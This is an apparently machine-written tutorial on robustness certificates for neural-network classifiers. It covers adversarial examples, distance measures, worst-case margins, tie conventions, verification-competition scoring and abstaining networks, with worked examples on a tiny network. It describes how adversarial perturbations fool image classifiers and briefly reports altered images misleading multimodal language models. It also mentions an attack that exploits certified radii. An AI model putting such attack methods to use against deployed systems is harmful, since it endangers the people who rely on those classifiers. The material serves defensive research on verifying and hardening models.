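# Robustness certificates for neural networks: what it means for a network to be certifiably robust at a labelled input

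## Classifiers, adversarial examples and the two ways to measure robustness

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no change to a particular input, within stated limits, can make a neural network assign that input to a wrong class. Research on certificates is part of machine learning security and draws on optimisation and the formal verification of software. It grew out of the discovery that image-recognition networks that classify ordinary photographs well can fail on copies altered too slightly for a person to notice. Engineers now use such networks in autonomous vehicles and in software that helps radiologists read scans, so it matters whether a given network can fail in this way and how to check.

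### From pixels to scores

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. It is a function that takes an input and returns a number for each class, called the *score* of that class. The class with the highest score is the *prediction*. The input is also a list of numbers. A grey image of h by w pixels becomes a list of h × w brightness values, usually from 0 for black to 1 for white, and a colour image has three values per pixel.

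A neural network computes the scores in stages called layers. Each layer multiplies its input list by a matrix of weights, adds a fixed number (a bias) to each result, and replaces negative results with zero. This last operation is called ReLU (rectified linear unit), written ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). *SoK*, a survey of certification methods (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), writes the layer as ReLU(Wz + b), where W is the matrix, z is the input list and b is the list of biases. The final layer omits the ReLU, so scores can be negative. Many papers also drop the biases to shorten their formulas, as *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) does when explaining its method. Training sets the weights and biases, and a certificate concerns the network after training, when they no longer change.

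Suppose a grey image has four pixels with brightness (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8), and a layer has two units, one for each row of its matrix. Unit A has weights (1, −2, 1, 1) and bias −0.1, so its sum is 0.2 − 1.0 + 0.5 + 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.4, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Unit B has weights (−1, −1, 1, 0) and no bias, so its sum is −0.2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.2, which ReLU turns into 0. The next layer receives (0.4, 0). Small changes to the pixels can change unit A's output immediately, but unit B's output stays at 0 until its sum rises above zero. The whole network is a linear function of the pixels as long as no unit switches between zero and non-zero, and these switches cause most of the difficulty in analysing it.

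Networks often output confidences instead of raw scores. The softmax function computes them by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so the confidences are positive and add up to 1. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so the prediction doesn't change. A confidence can be very high even when the network is wrong.

### Adversarial examples

*Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certifiable networks by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), traces the discovery to two groups. Battista Biggio and his co-workers came from computer security and were looking for inputs that would evade a classifier. Christian Szegedy and his co-workers independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers. Szegedy's group used the term *adversarial example* for an altered input that looks like the original to a person but that the network gets wrong.

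Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the best-known adversarial example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They took a photograph of a panda and raised or lowered its pixel values by 0.007. On the scale used by GoogLeNet, the classifier they attacked, that is the smallest change an 8-bit image file can record. A person sees no difference between the two pictures. GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to *Convolutional neural networks*, a radiology overview that reprints the pictures.

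Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attribute adversarial examples to many tiny changes adding up. If each pixel in the input to unit A moves by 0.1, upward where its weight is positive and downward where it is negative, the image becomes (0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9) and the unit's output rises from 0.4 to 0.9. The rise is the step multiplied by the total size of the weights, 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 1 + 1) = 0.5. With n inputs, weights of average size m and a step of ε, the rise is εmn, so it grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves further than before. A colour image of 200 by 200 pixels has 120,000 values. If the weights have size 0.01, a step of 0.007 adds 8.4 to the sum. Steps of the same size in random directions mostly cancel and typically change the sum by only εm√n, about 0.02. Camera noise therefore seldom produces an adversarial example, whereas a deliberate search often does.

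This arithmetic is exact for a linear function but approximate for a network, because units can switch on or off as the input changes. Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99% by changing pixel values by 0.25, which left the digits readable. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of digits altered the same way, which is good evidence that it behaves linearly enough for the sum to matter. Training a network on randomly perturbed digits hardly helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% in two versions of the experiment.

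Models newer than the networks of 2014 still have this weakness. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports that altered images led GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to describe the content of a different picture, with success rates of up to 97%.

### Measuring the size of a change

Any claim of robustness needs a limit on how much the input can change, because replacing all the pixels can turn a picture of a panda into a picture of a gibbon. Most work measures the change with one of two distances. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines both for pixel values between 0 and 1. The *largest change*, written L∞, is the biggest difference at any single position, however many positions differ. The *Euclidean distance*, written L2, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

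The four-pixel image shows how the two measures differ. Moving every pixel by 0.1, as above, gives a largest change of 0.1 and a Euclidean distance of √(0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.2. Darkening only the second pixel, from 0.5 to 0.3, gives the same Euclidean distance but a largest change of 0.2. A limit of 0.1 on the largest change therefore allows the first alteration but not the second, while a Euclidean limit of 0.2 allows both. For an image of only two pixels, one can draw the permitted alterations as a square around the original under the largest change, and as a disc under Euclidean distance.

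The gap widens with the number of pixels. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 colour values each. Researchers commonly test on it with a limit of 8/255 on the change to any one value, which is eight steps on the 8-bit scale, or a limit of 0.5 on the Euclidean distance. Proving robustness under one of these limits does not prove it under the other. Changing every value by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 1.74, well over the limit of 0.5. Changing a single value by 0.5 stays within the Euclidean limit but is about sixteen times the 8/255 limit.

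Neither distance matches human vision closely, and Carlini and Wagner concede that no known distance does. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, explain that these distances are still useful in practice because people agree that every image within a small enough distance of the original shows the same thing. The true region of images that show a panda is surely larger and less regular in shape, but nobody can specify it.

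### Searching for a failure and proving that there is none

For a given image, distance measure and *radius* ε (the limit on the distance), either the network errs on some image within the radius or it errs on none.

An *attack* is a search for such an image. A program alters the pixels, usually in the direction that increases the network's error, and stops when the prediction is wrong. Anyone can confirm a successful attack by running the network on the altered image. If the attack fails, such an image may still exist, because a different search, or the same search from another starting point, might find it. There are usually too many allowed images to try them all. With 256 brightness levels and a largest change of 0.1, each pixel of the four-pixel image can take about 51 values, which gives nearly seven million images. A CIFAR-10 image with a largest change of 8/255 allows up to 17 levels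 in each of 3,072 positions, so the number of combinations can have 3,780 digits.

A *certificate* covers all the permitted images with one calculation of how far the scores can move. Unit A, for example, starts at 0.4, and changing each pixel by up to 0.1 cannot raise it above 0.9, because at that point every weight has contributed as much as it can. This limit holds for every permitted image, including those nobody would think to try. A full certificate requires calculating such limits layer by layer, up to the scores. If the correct class stays ahead even under the most pessimistic limits, there is no adversarial example within the radius.

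Because the calculation is pessimistic, it may combine the worst case for one unit with the worst case for another even though no single image produces both. The limits are then too wide, and the proof fails even if the network is robust. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 treatment of deep learning theory, warns of this problem with loose certificates and also states that a single failed attack is not evidence of robustness. The second warning is a little too strong. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) treats surviving a stronger attack as stronger evidence, which seems right, because a failed search is evidence of robustness to the extent that it would probably have found an adversarial example if one existed. But nobody knows this probability for a new network, and however high it is, the evidence is never a proof.

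For a single image, an attack can give an upper bound on the smallest distance at which the network errs, and a certificate can give a lower bound. If an attack finds an adversarial example at a distance of 0.08 and a certificate holds at a radius of 0.03, the smallest distance is greater than 0.03 and at most 0.08. Radii in between stay undecided until someone finds a better attack or a tighter proof. Over a whole test set, attacks give a lower bound on the number of failures and certificates give an upper bound. As Goodfellow and Papernot put it, a tester who finds n failures knows that there are at least n, whereas security calls for a guarantee that there are at most n.

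Being robust and being easy to certify are also separate properties of a network, and Brau and colleagues give an example of each without the other. Heavy training on altered images may produce a network that is hard to mislead but that nobody can prove anything useful about. A linear classifier is easy to certify because a simple formula gives the exact distance to the nearest error, but that distance may be tiny.

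### Why researchers wanted certificates

Until 2018, most researchers who proposed a defence against adversarial examples tested it by attacking it themselves, and the results did not last. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then designed attacks that succeeded on every image they tried. Raghunathan and colleagues report that another defence, which transformed each image before classifying it, lasted five days. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine uncertified defences from one leading conference. They defeated six completely and one partially, mostly because the defences made the useful search direction hard to compute without removing the network's errors. They point out that a defender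 has to rule out every possible attack, because an attacker needs only one that works.

Adversarial training, which puts adversarial examples into the training data, offers no proof of robustness, but its claims held up under the same examination, and later versions are much better. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier compared in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gets 93.6% of ordinary test images right, and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with changes of at most 8/255. The attacks found adversarial examples for the difference, about 18% of the test images. We know only that these four attacks found none for the remaining 75.28%.

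Certificates were meant to give an answer for such images, one that would also hold against attacks not yet invented. For years, nobody could compute them for networks of practical size. The earliest system that Goodfellow and Papernot describe, from 2010, handled networks with fewer than a dozen hidden units. In 2017 they still wrote, "We should verify, but so far we only know how to test." Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang were among those who tried to change this, and said they hoped to end the contest between defenders and attackers.

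To establish robustness today, one first writes down the exact condition to prove, then chooses the label, the permitted perturbations and the radius. One then tries an attack, because it takes little compute and a single success shows that the network is not robust at that input. If the attack fails, one calculates a bound on the worst case. If the bound is too loose to settle the question, a slower search through separate cases may settle it. Designers can also build a network so that the bound is easy to compute. Repeating this process over a test set gives the percentage of inputs at which the network is proved robust, but the proofs still need to be checked.

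## The condition to prove: no competing class can overtake the label

A classifier that predicts more than one class has boundaries between classes, and a small change can push an input near a boundary across it. No useful classifier can therefore be robust everywhere, as Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) point out in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. The condition to prove instead concerns one *labelled input* at a time, which is an input x with a label y, the class that someone has assigned to it. Every other class is a *competing class*.

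### The worst-case margin

Suppose the network receives an altered input x′ and gives class j the score f_j(x′). The *margin* of a competing class j is its score minus the label's score:

m_j(x′) = f_j(x′) − f_y(x′)

A negative margin means that the label is ahead, and a positive margin means that class j has overtaken it. The claim covers a *perturbation set* S, which usually contains every input within the radius ε of x, including x itself. The *worst-case margin* of class j is the largest margin that the class reaches anywhere in S:

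M_j = max m_j(x′) over all x′ in S

Raghunathan and colleagues call a network *certifiably robust* on (x, y) if M_j < 0 for every competing class j.

Both scores in a margin belong to the same altered input. Suppose the label's score is x1 + 1 and a competing class's score is x1 + 0.9, where x1 can lie anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. The margin, which is the competing score minus the label's score, is −0.1 at every point, so the competing class never overtakes the label. The competing class's highest score, 1.0, is above the label's lowest, 0.9, but these scores occur at different inputs, x1 = 0.1 and x1 = −0.1.

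The original input x is in S, so a network that misclassifies x fails the condition immediately. Tobler and colleagues use a different definition, under which a network is robust if its prediction stays the same throughout the set. A network that gives the same wrong answer everywhere in S meets their definition but not the one above. (Whether the label itself is right is a separate matter, which comes up when one chooses the label.)

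Some input in S has a margin equal to the maximum, M_j, because S includes its boundary and the scores change continuously. If M_j is positive, that input is an adversarial example.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate their method with two hidden units:

z1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

z2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

Three scores turn this pair into a small classifier:

A = 0.25 (the label)

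B = z1 + z2

C = z1 + 0.03

The input is (0, 0), and each coordinate may change by at most 0.1, so S is a square with corners at (±0.1, ±0.1). The coordinates can be negative because they are not pixel values. At the original input, both hidden units output 0, and the scores are 0.25 for the label, 0 for B and 0.03 for C. The label is ahead, with margins of −0.25 for B and −0.22 for C.

The value of z1 + z2 depends on which units are on. If both are off, the sum is 0. If only one is on, it is x1 + x2 or x1 − x2. If both are on, x2 cancels and the sum is 2x1. None of these can exceed 0.2 inside the square, and the sum reaches 0.2 everywhere on the edge where x1 = 0.1. The worst case for B is therefore M_B = 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05.

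Class C depends only on z1, which is largest at the corner (0.1, 0.1), where it equals 0.2. So M_C = 0.2 + 0.03 − 0.25 = −0.02. Both worst-case margins are negative, so the network is certifiably robust at this input and radius.

This calculation was easy because two units have only four combinations of on and off. A network with n hidden units can have up to 2ⁿ. *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (Chiu and Zhang, 2023) notes that the running time of exact methods grows exponentially with the number of units in the worst case.

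For larger networks, Raghunathan and colleagues therefore write M_j as an optimisation problem with a variable for every hidden unit as well as for every input value. Let h(0) be the altered input, let h(k) be the list of outputs of hidden layer k, and let K be the number of hidden layers. The problem is then:

maximise (w_j − w_y) · h(K) + (c_j − c_y)

subject to h(k) = ReLU(W(k) h(k−1) + b(k)) for k = 1, …, K

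and every coordinate of h(0) lies within ε of the same coordinate of x

Here w_j and c_j are the weights and constant that produce the score of class j from the last hidden layer. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For class C of the small network, the problem is to maximise z1 − 0.22 subject to the two equations for z1 and z2, with x1 and x2 between −0.1 and 0.1.

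The extra variables add no freedom, because the choice of h(0) determines all the others, so the maximum is still M_j. The quantity to maximise is now a weighted sum, and the limits on the input are simple inequalities. Only the ReLU equations make the problem difficult. A unit that receives −1 outputs 0, and a unit that receives 1 outputs 1. The midpoint of these two cases is a unit that receives 0 and outputs 0.5, but a ReLU that receives 0 outputs 0. The permitted combinations therefore do not form a convex set, and a solver that moves to the best nearby point may miss a better one elsewhere. Most methods for bounding M_j replace the ReLU equations with looser conditions that do form a convex set.

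### Why every competing class needs its own maximum

The label has to outscore every competing class, because a single class that overtakes it causes an error. Suppose we check only class B of the small network, at a radius of 0.12. The worst-case margin of B is 0.24 − 0.25 = −0.01, so B never overtakes the label. But at the corner (0.12, 0.12) class C has a score of 0.27, and the network misclassifies that point. The result for B is correct, but it doesn't show that the network is robust. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) calls robustness against one class *targeted robustness* and robustness against all competing classes *full robustness*.

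The worst point for one class may also be harmless for another. At (0.1, −0.1), class B is at its maximum of 0.2, but z1 is 0 and class C is still at 0.03. We also can't tell from the scores at the original input which class could overtake the label. If the network had a fourth class D with the score 2 × z1, D would tie with B for last place at (0, 0) but reach 0.4 at (0.1, 0.1), well above the label's score.

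Programs for checking robustness reflect this asymmetry. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition for such programs, in which each problem file defines a counterexample instead of the desired property. For robustness, a counterexample is an input in the perturbation set at which the network predicts any one of the competing classes. A tool proves robustness by showing that no such input exists, and disproves it by producing one.

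In *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026) check the competing classes one at a time. For each class, their procedure tries a fast method first and moves to a slower one only if the fast one fails. It returns "robust" if every class passes, and stops with "uncertified" at the first class that even the slowest method cannot rule out. This can save time because most classes are easy to rule out. On MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, it reduced the average time by up to 86.3% while certifying at least as many images as the slower method it was compared against.

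With ten digits there are nine maxima to find per image. With ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, there are 999, which Boyer and colleagues consider too many for the slower methods. They combine the searches into one problem by adding a switch for each competing class, set to 0 or 1, and requiring exactly one to be 1. The solver then chooses both the class and the altered input. They prove that the combined problem's maximum equals the largest of the separate maxima, since both approaches search the same classes and inputs. In the small network at radius 0.1, the solver would switch on C and return −0.02.

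The combined problem still covers every class, and its exact answer is enough to decide robustness. It does not give the margins of the other classes, which would be useful for finding out which confusions are likely.

### Ties

For any radius ε, the two worst-case margins of the small network are M_B = 2ε − 0.25 and M_C = 2ε − 0.22. Class C therefore ties with the label at a radius of 0.11, at the single point (0.11, 0.11), where both have a score of 0.25.

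| Radius | M_B | M_C | Both below zero? | Both at or below zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.02 | yes | yes |
| 0.11 | −0.03 | 0 | no | yes |
| 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.02 | no | no |

Under the definition of Raghunathan and colleagues, the network is not certifiably robust at 0.11. Maleki and colleagues also count a tie as a failure, as does *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026). But *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2021) treats a tie as safe. It requires only that each worst-case margin is at or below zero, which means that no class scores higher than the label on any altered input.

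Papers also differ in the order of subtraction. Boyer and colleagues subtract the competing score from the label's score and require the minimum to be zero or more, which is the same condition as that of Anderson and colleagues with the sign reversed. Chiu and Zhang subtract in the same order as Boyer and colleagues but require a minimum strictly above zero. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues treat ties both ways, allowing a margin of zero when they state the property to prove but testing whether the maximum is below zero.

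The correct version depends on what the program does when two scores are equal. The usual rule, which Tobler and colleagues write out, is to predict whichever tied class comes first in the list. If the small network lists its classes as A, B, C, it predicts A at the tie and makes no error at radius 0.11. If C comes first instead, a network with the same scores predicts C, which is an error. The strict condition is safe with either order, but it rejects some networks that never err.

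From here on, we use the non-strict definition of *certifiably robust*, which requires every worst-case margin to be at or below zero and gives ties to the label. This definition fits better with the usual idea of a successful attack. Raghunathan and colleagues count an attack as successful only if a competing class scores higher than the label, so under their strict definition of robustness, the small network at radius 0.11 is neither robust nor open to attack. Under the non-strict definition, every network is either robust or open to attack, but not both.

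Tobler and colleagues found an exploitable flaw in an earlier certifier by Leino and co-workers, which certified any output whose scores were all equal, at every radius. A tiny change to an input with tied scores can put another class ahead, so the certificate is nearly worthless. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that makes every score zero, and Tobler and colleagues confirmed that this works on three image classifiers. Their own certifier requires the leading class to be ahead by strictly more than the gap can shrink, so it never certifies an output whose scores are all equal.

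Exact ties are rare in practice. Near-ties cause more trouble because computers round their results, so two programs running the same network can rank two almost equal scores differently. The competition used to accept counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct, because one tool could prove the property while another found a counterexample only to a loosened version of it.

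Under the 2026 rules, the altered input must lie exactly in the perturbation set. If a competing class then wins in a fixed reference run of the network, the counterexample is accepted. If the class falls short by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count against tools that proved robustness. For example, at a radius of 0.10996 the small network is robust under either convention, but C comes within 0.00008 of the label at the corner. A tool that submitted this corner would be wrong about the network but would still get its points. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, and it is hard to see how to do much better while the reference run itself has rounding errors.

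### The fact and the proof

The word "certifiably" is a little misleading, because the definition does not mention certificates. M_j depends on the network, the labelled input and the perturbation set, and its value is the same whether or not anyone has calculated it. The small network was therefore certifiably robust at radius 0.1 before the calculation above. Melis and colleagues call essentially the same property "adversarially robust", which is less likely to mislead.

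A *certificate* proves that no competing class can overtake the label. It gives a number L_j for every competing class j, with a proof that M_j ≤ L_j, and every L_j must be at or below zero. L_j need not be close to M_j. For class C at radius 0.1, where M_C is −0.02, a proved bound of −0.001 works as well as −0.02. A proved bound of 0.01 is also true, but it certifies nothing because it doesn't rule out C overtaking the label.

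Maleki and colleagues use the term "false negative" for a robust input that does not receive a certificate. A correct proof rules out the opposite error, which is certifying an input where the network is not robust.

### Broken, certified or undecided

An attack approaches the worst-case margin from the other side. Suppose a search stops at an altered input a in the perturbation set. M_j is the maximum over the whole set, and a is one of its members, so the margin at a cannot be larger than M_j. Together with the proved bound, this gives

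m_j(a) ≤ M_j ≤ L_j

*Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) starts from a longer version of this chain, in which the middle term is the result of the best possible attack. In general nobody can compute that term quickly, but the two outer terms are often sufficient.

If m_j(a) is positive for any competing class j, then M_j is positive too, a is an adversarial example, and the input is *broken*. If L_j is zero or negative for every competing class, the input is *certified*. Otherwise it is *undecided*, because the attack has failed and at least one L_j is still positive. An input can never be both broken and certified, because the chain would then require a positive m_j(a) to be no greater than an L_j that is zero or negative. If two programs return these two verdicts for the same input, one of the verdicts is wrong.

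For the same small network at radius 0.1, suppose an attack stops at (0.1, 0), where the margins are −0.05 for B and −0.12 for C, and a program proves the bounds L_B = 0.15 and L_C = −0.02. Class C cannot overtake the label because L_C is negative, even though the attack stopped far from the worst case for C. For B, the attack reached the exact worst-case margin, but from its result and L_B we can conclude only that M_B lies between −0.05 and 0.15, so the input is undecided.

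In competition scoring, a wrong verdict is much worse than no verdict. Ladner and colleagues report that a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, gets nothing for running out of time or returning "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Guessing on hard problems would therefore raise a tool's score only if more than 93.75% of the guesses were right. The organisers usually don't know the true answer in advance, so when tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample has to produce it.

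Ma and Sojoudi (2020) point out in *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* that a positive bound alone is not enough to tell whether the network is weak or the bound is loose. Both cases occur. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten eight that a network still classified correctly after a 200-step attack, repeated from 10 random starting points, that could change each pixel by up to 0.1. An exhaustive search then found an altered version within the same limit that the network classified as a two.

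Chiu and Zhang give an example of the opposite kind. Attacks on one of their networks left 77.4% of test inputs correctly classified, but the standard bounds certified only 20.9%. Using a tighter method, they certified 76.2%, so more than half of the test inputs had been undecided only because the standard bounds were loose.

The margin that an attack reaches can hint at whether an uncertified image is breakable or is robust but has too loose a bound. When Raghunathan and colleagues tested their bounds on an adversarially trained digit classifier, an attack broke 9% of the images and the bounds left 18% uncertified. Since broken images can never be certified, the other 9% were undecided. Across their tests, the attack brought the nearest competing class to an average margin of −1.2 on uncertified images and −4.5 on certified ones. They suspect that a stronger attack might break many of the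 uncertified images. That is plausible, but a slightly loose bound is also most likely to fail when the label's lead is small, so the same numbers would appear if most of these images were robust.

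## Choosing the label, the perturbations and the radius

Someone has to choose the label y and the perturbation set S before a program can test whether M_j ≤ 0. A bad choice can make a correct proof useless, because no later calculation checks that y is the right class or that S contains the changes that matter.

### True label or predicted label

In a test, y is the true label, so a certificate proves that the network correctly classifies the original image and every permitted perturbation of it. A system in use receives unlabelled images, so it has to use its own prediction as y. Its certificate then proves only that the prediction stays the same throughout S.

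Suppose the true class of the input (0, 0) is C. The small network predicts A everywhere within a radius of 0.1 of this input, so its prediction is stable but wrong. If the label is C, the condition fails at (0, 0) itself.

Real classifiers often receive certificates for wrong predictions. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports results for randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most frequent answer. On ImageNet, at a Euclidean radius of 0.14, this method certified the predicted class for 70.06% of images, but the prediction was both certified and correct for only 56.08%. About one certificate in five was therefore for a wrong answer.

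In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) use this gap to argue that certificates do not yet make models secure. Papers usually present a certified radius as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. This assumes that the starting image is clean and correctly classified, but the proof only bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction. If the starting image is already an adversarial example, that nearest input may well be one the network classifies correctly. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate cannot be used to tell whether someone has attacked the input.

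Their example is a classifier that ignores its input and always predicts the same class, with a fixed average vote of 0.75. Every input gets a true certificate, but the classifier is useless. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) showed that a working classifier can also give wrong answers with strong certificates. They altered an ImageNet photograph so that a smoothed classifier mislabelled it with a certified radius of 0.24, larger than the original's 0.13.

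One reply is that the guarantee has always been for labelled inputs. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang defined certifiable robustness for a pair (x, y), and Cullen and colleagues accept that the usual reading is valid given "oracle level knowledge of the true class", which academic tests assume. Under that definition, the constant classifier is not certifiably robust at inputs it misclassifies. On a test set with ten equally common classes, it is right 10% of the time, so its certified accuracy (the share of test images that it classifies correctly and that have a certificate) is 10% at every radius.

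A deployed system doesn't have true labels for its inputs, but its certificates still limit what an attacker can do. Suppose an attacker changes a clean image x into x′, which is at most ε away, and the system certifies its prediction for x′ at radius ε. Distance is the same in both directions, so x lies in the perturbation set around x′, and the network would have predicted the same class for x. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe the standard way to use a certificate as acting on the prediction if the received input is certified and otherwise *abstaining*, or giving no answer.

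If an attack changes the prediction and the altered image still receives a certificate of radius r, the attack must have moved the image by more than r. Ghiasi and colleagues designed such an attack, with changes that are large in Euclidean distance but smooth enough to look natural. They note that the certificates remain technically correct.

The dispute is therefore mostly about whether real attackers stay within the radius. Cullen and colleagues agree that attackers who do cannot change a certified prediction, but they expect many to go outside it, and they reasonably worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to drop other precautions. A certificate at the received input rules out every successful attack within the radius, while a missing certificate may only mean that the bound was loose. So they go too far in arguing that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information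 a certificate scheme offers.

They also recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. An earlier paper, *Et Tu Certifications* (2023), describes an attack that needs fewer steps because it uses certified radii to skip regions where no adversarial example can exist.

### Certifying an input that may already have changed

A test result at radius ε does not always hold for a running system that faces an attacker with the same limit. The small network is robust at (0, 0) with a radius of 0.1. If an attacker moves the input to (0.05, 0.05), the prediction is still A. But the system has to check everything within 0.1 of the input it received, including (0.15, 0.15), where C scores 0.33 and beats A, so it finds no certificate and abstains.

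To keep answering under every change of size ε, the system needs the clean input to be robust at 2ε, because the attacker can move the input by ε and the certificate must cover a further ε around the changed input. The small network ties at 0.11, so at this input the system can keep answering if the attacker is limited to 0.055. If the attacker's limit is between 0.055 and 0.11, the attacker cannot cause a wrong answer but can stop the system from answering, which may matter in a vehicle that needs to read a road sign.

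Some perturbations work in only one direction. If an attacker can insert words into a message but not delete any, the original is the received message with the inserted words removed, so the system has to check what happens when words are deleted. The set to check, which Zargarbashi and colleagues call the *inverse ball*, contains every original from which the attacker could have produced the received input. For the usual distances, this set is the same as the perturbation set.

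### Networks that abstain near class boundaries

In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) introduce GloRo nets, which have an extra output for "abstain" and use it in a strip along each decision boundary. They call a classifier *globally robust* at ε if any two inputs within ε of each other receive the same label, unless the classifier abstains on at least one of them.

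To score "abstain", the network takes each competing label's score, adds the most by which the top label's lead over it could shrink within the radius, and uses the largest result. In the small network, A's score is constant, while the scores of B and C can rise by at most twice the largest change in the input. At (0, 0) with a radius of 0.1, the results are 0 + 0.2 for B and 0.03 + 0.2 for C, so "abstain" scores 0.23 and A wins with 0.25. At (0.05, 0.05), C scores 0.13, so "abstain" scores 0.33, which is more than A's 0.25, and the network gives no answer.

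Leino and colleagues prove that whenever such a network names a class, the original network's prediction is the same everywhere within the radius. The proof relies on a valid upper bound on how fast each score can change, known as a Lipschitz bound. They also prove that a network built with radius ε/2 is globally robust at ε. If the network names a class for each of two inputs at most ε apart, the point halfway between them is within ε/2 of each, so both classes must match the original network's prediction there.

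Abstention deals with inputs near a boundary, but an input deep inside the wrong region still gets a confident, certified and wrong answer. A network that always abstains is also globally robust, as is Cullen and colleagues' constant classifier. Leino and colleagues therefore train the network as though "abstain" were always a mistake, and they report the share of test inputs that it both classifies correctly and certifies. On MNIST, with a Euclidean radius of 1.58, that share was 63%.

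### Pixel limits, rescaling and changes of distance

A distance and a radius don't fully describe the perturbation set, because pixel values have limits. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the radius is 0.3, a pixel at 0.2 can fall only to 0, not to −0.1. Removing the impossible values, known as clipping, makes the perturbation set smaller. A certificate for the unclipped set also covers the clipped one, but an attack has to stay inside the limits, so an "adversarial example" with a brightness of −0.05 doesn't disprove a claim that covers only valid images.

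The meaning of a radius also depends on the scale of the pixel values. A traffic-sign benchmark described by Ladner and colleagues uses radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15. These must refer to a scale from 0 to 255, because on a scale from 0 to 1 a radius of 1 would permit every possible image. A radius of 15 on the larger scale is about 0.059 on the smaller one.

Many programs also subtract a mean from each colour value and divide by a standard deviation before the first layer. If the standard deviation is 0.25 for red and 0.2 for blue, a change of 0.03 becomes 0.12 in red and 0.15 in blue. A limit of 0.12 on the rescaled values would permit a change of 0.03 in red but only 0.024 in blue. A certified radius of 8/255 on values divided by 0.25 is a radius of only 2/255 on the original image.

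A certificate under one distance implies one under the other, sometimes at a smaller radius. The largest change never exceeds the Euclidean distance, so a certificate for a largest change of r also covers every image within a Euclidean distance of r. But changing all d values of an image by s moves it a Euclidean distance of s√d, so a Euclidean certificate of radius r covers a largest change of only r/√d. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so a Euclidean radius of 0.5 covers a largest change of about 0.009, or 2.3/255, which is enough for a claim at 2/255.

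Cullen and colleagues give the general rule for the family of ℓ_p distances, in which p = 2 is Euclidean distance and p = ∞ is the largest change. If the certificate uses ℓ_p with radius r and the attacker is limited in ℓ_q, the guaranteed radius is

min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) × r

The converted radius is safe but often smaller than necessary. The small network ties at a largest change of 0.11, so conversion gives a Euclidean radius of 0.11. The true Euclidean radius can be calculated directly. Within a Euclidean distance r of (0, 0), the highest score of B is 2r, at (r, 0), and the highest score of C is √2 × r + 0.03. B reaches the label's score of 0.25 at r = 0.125, and C reaches it at about 0.156, so the true radius is 0.125. B is therefore the first class to tie with the label under Euclidean distance, whereas C is the first under the largest change. Converting 0.125 back to a largest change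 gives 0.125/√2, or about 0.088, although the network is robust up to 0.11.

The set doesn't have to be symmetric around the original input. *Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness for Neural Networks*, by Li, Ji and colleagues, gives the example of a classifier that takes a single value x between 0 and 1 and switches class at 0.5. For x = 0.3, the largest symmetric interval with the same prediction is 0.1 to 0.5, but the prediction is the same from 0 to 0.5. The paper's method gives every input value its own lower and upper limit and searches for the box with the greatest volume that it can certify. In the small network, both hidden units shrink or stay at zero as x1 falls, so lowering x1 never moves the prediction closer to B or C. With x2 between −0.11 and 0.11, x1 can take any value up to 0.11 without changing the prediction.

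Such a box describes the network well, because it shows which changes the network can tolerate. It is less useful as a security claim, because an attacker will not avoid directions where the certificate is weak. A security claim should start from what an attacker can do.

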